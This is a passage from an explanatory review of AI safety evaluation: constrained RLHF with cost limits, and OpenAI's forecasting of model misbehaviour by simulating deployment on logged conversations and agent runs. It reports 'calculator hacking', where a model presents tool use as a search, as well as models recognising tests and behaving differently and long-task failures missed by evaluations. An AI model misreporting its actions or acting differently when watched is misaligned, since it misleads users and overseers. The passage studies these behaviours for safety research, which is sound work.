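The threshold is also hard to interpret. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added training terms that pushed harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their training doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so a model could pass even if a minority of its responses were very harmful.

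HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, as scored by the cost model. A GPT-4-series judge also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. For Llama, it rated HC-RLHF better on harmlessness in 46 cases and Safe RLHF better in 29, with 25 ties. For Qwen2.5, it rated HC-RLHF better in 49 cases and Safe RLHF better in 33, with 18 ties. The judge's ratings are more independent evidence than the cost model's scores, because the cost model also guided the training.

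To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1. It never returned an unsafe model, as measured by the cost model. Even if the runs were independent, this would show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. They also tried five limits from 0 down to −12 on Llama. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they tried each limit only once.

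### New responses to old conversations

Real conversations are a better guide to what users will ask than a research data set. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses them to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. Researchers take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automatic grader checks these responses for particular kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

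Let h be a conversation up to the user's message, d(h) its frequency, and H(h, y) equal to 1 if response y is harmful and 0 if it is not. The method estimates

Σ d_old(h) × π_new(y | h) × H(h, y),

while the rate after release is

Σ d_new(h) × π_new(y | h) × H(h, y).

The new model writes the response in both, so only the conversations are off-policy. By the tenth exchange of a conversation, the older model has written nine responses, and the user has been reacting to them. If the new model would have made a mistake in the third exchange, the log doesn't include the complaint the user would have made about it. The old responses can also influence the new model directly. Gonuguntla notes that a model taking over a run picks up its predecessor's style from the message history.

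OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production measurements, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5-series releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

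For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Suppose a developer had based this forecast on 200,000 responses and set a limit of 10 per 100,000. The log would have contained three or four cases, so the exact 95% upper bound would have been below 5 per 100,000. The developer would have issued a false certificate, because the bound allows for chance but not for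 a difference between the test and real use.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This removed the mismatch in the conversations, so any remaining error came from the test environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The older conversations therefore caused less error than one might expect. But the two models were successive versions of the same product, and the data excluded business accounts, file attachments and coding agents.

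### Tool results and long tasks

The log has no result for a command that only the new model would give, and running that command for real could change files or contact outside systems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which another language model supplied the results instead. The test used 120,000 logged runs of a GPT-5.4 coding agent to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only connections to other systems.

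With this extra information, a model trying to distinguish simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance. When GPT-5.4 continued its own logged runs, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. This is the easiest case because the original run probably contains many of the results the simulator needs. A different model may depart from the log immediately, as most of Gonuguntla's did, and the simulator then has to make up results that nobody can check against a recording.

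Using real conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to normal use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

Outside researchers can use public conversations in the same way. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection and five of its models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

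OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even in a perfect test environment, showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in ten million responses would take about 30 million responses without a single case.

The method also regenerates only one response per conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments did not test agents that work for hours. Such an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole trajectories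 before restoring access for a limited group.
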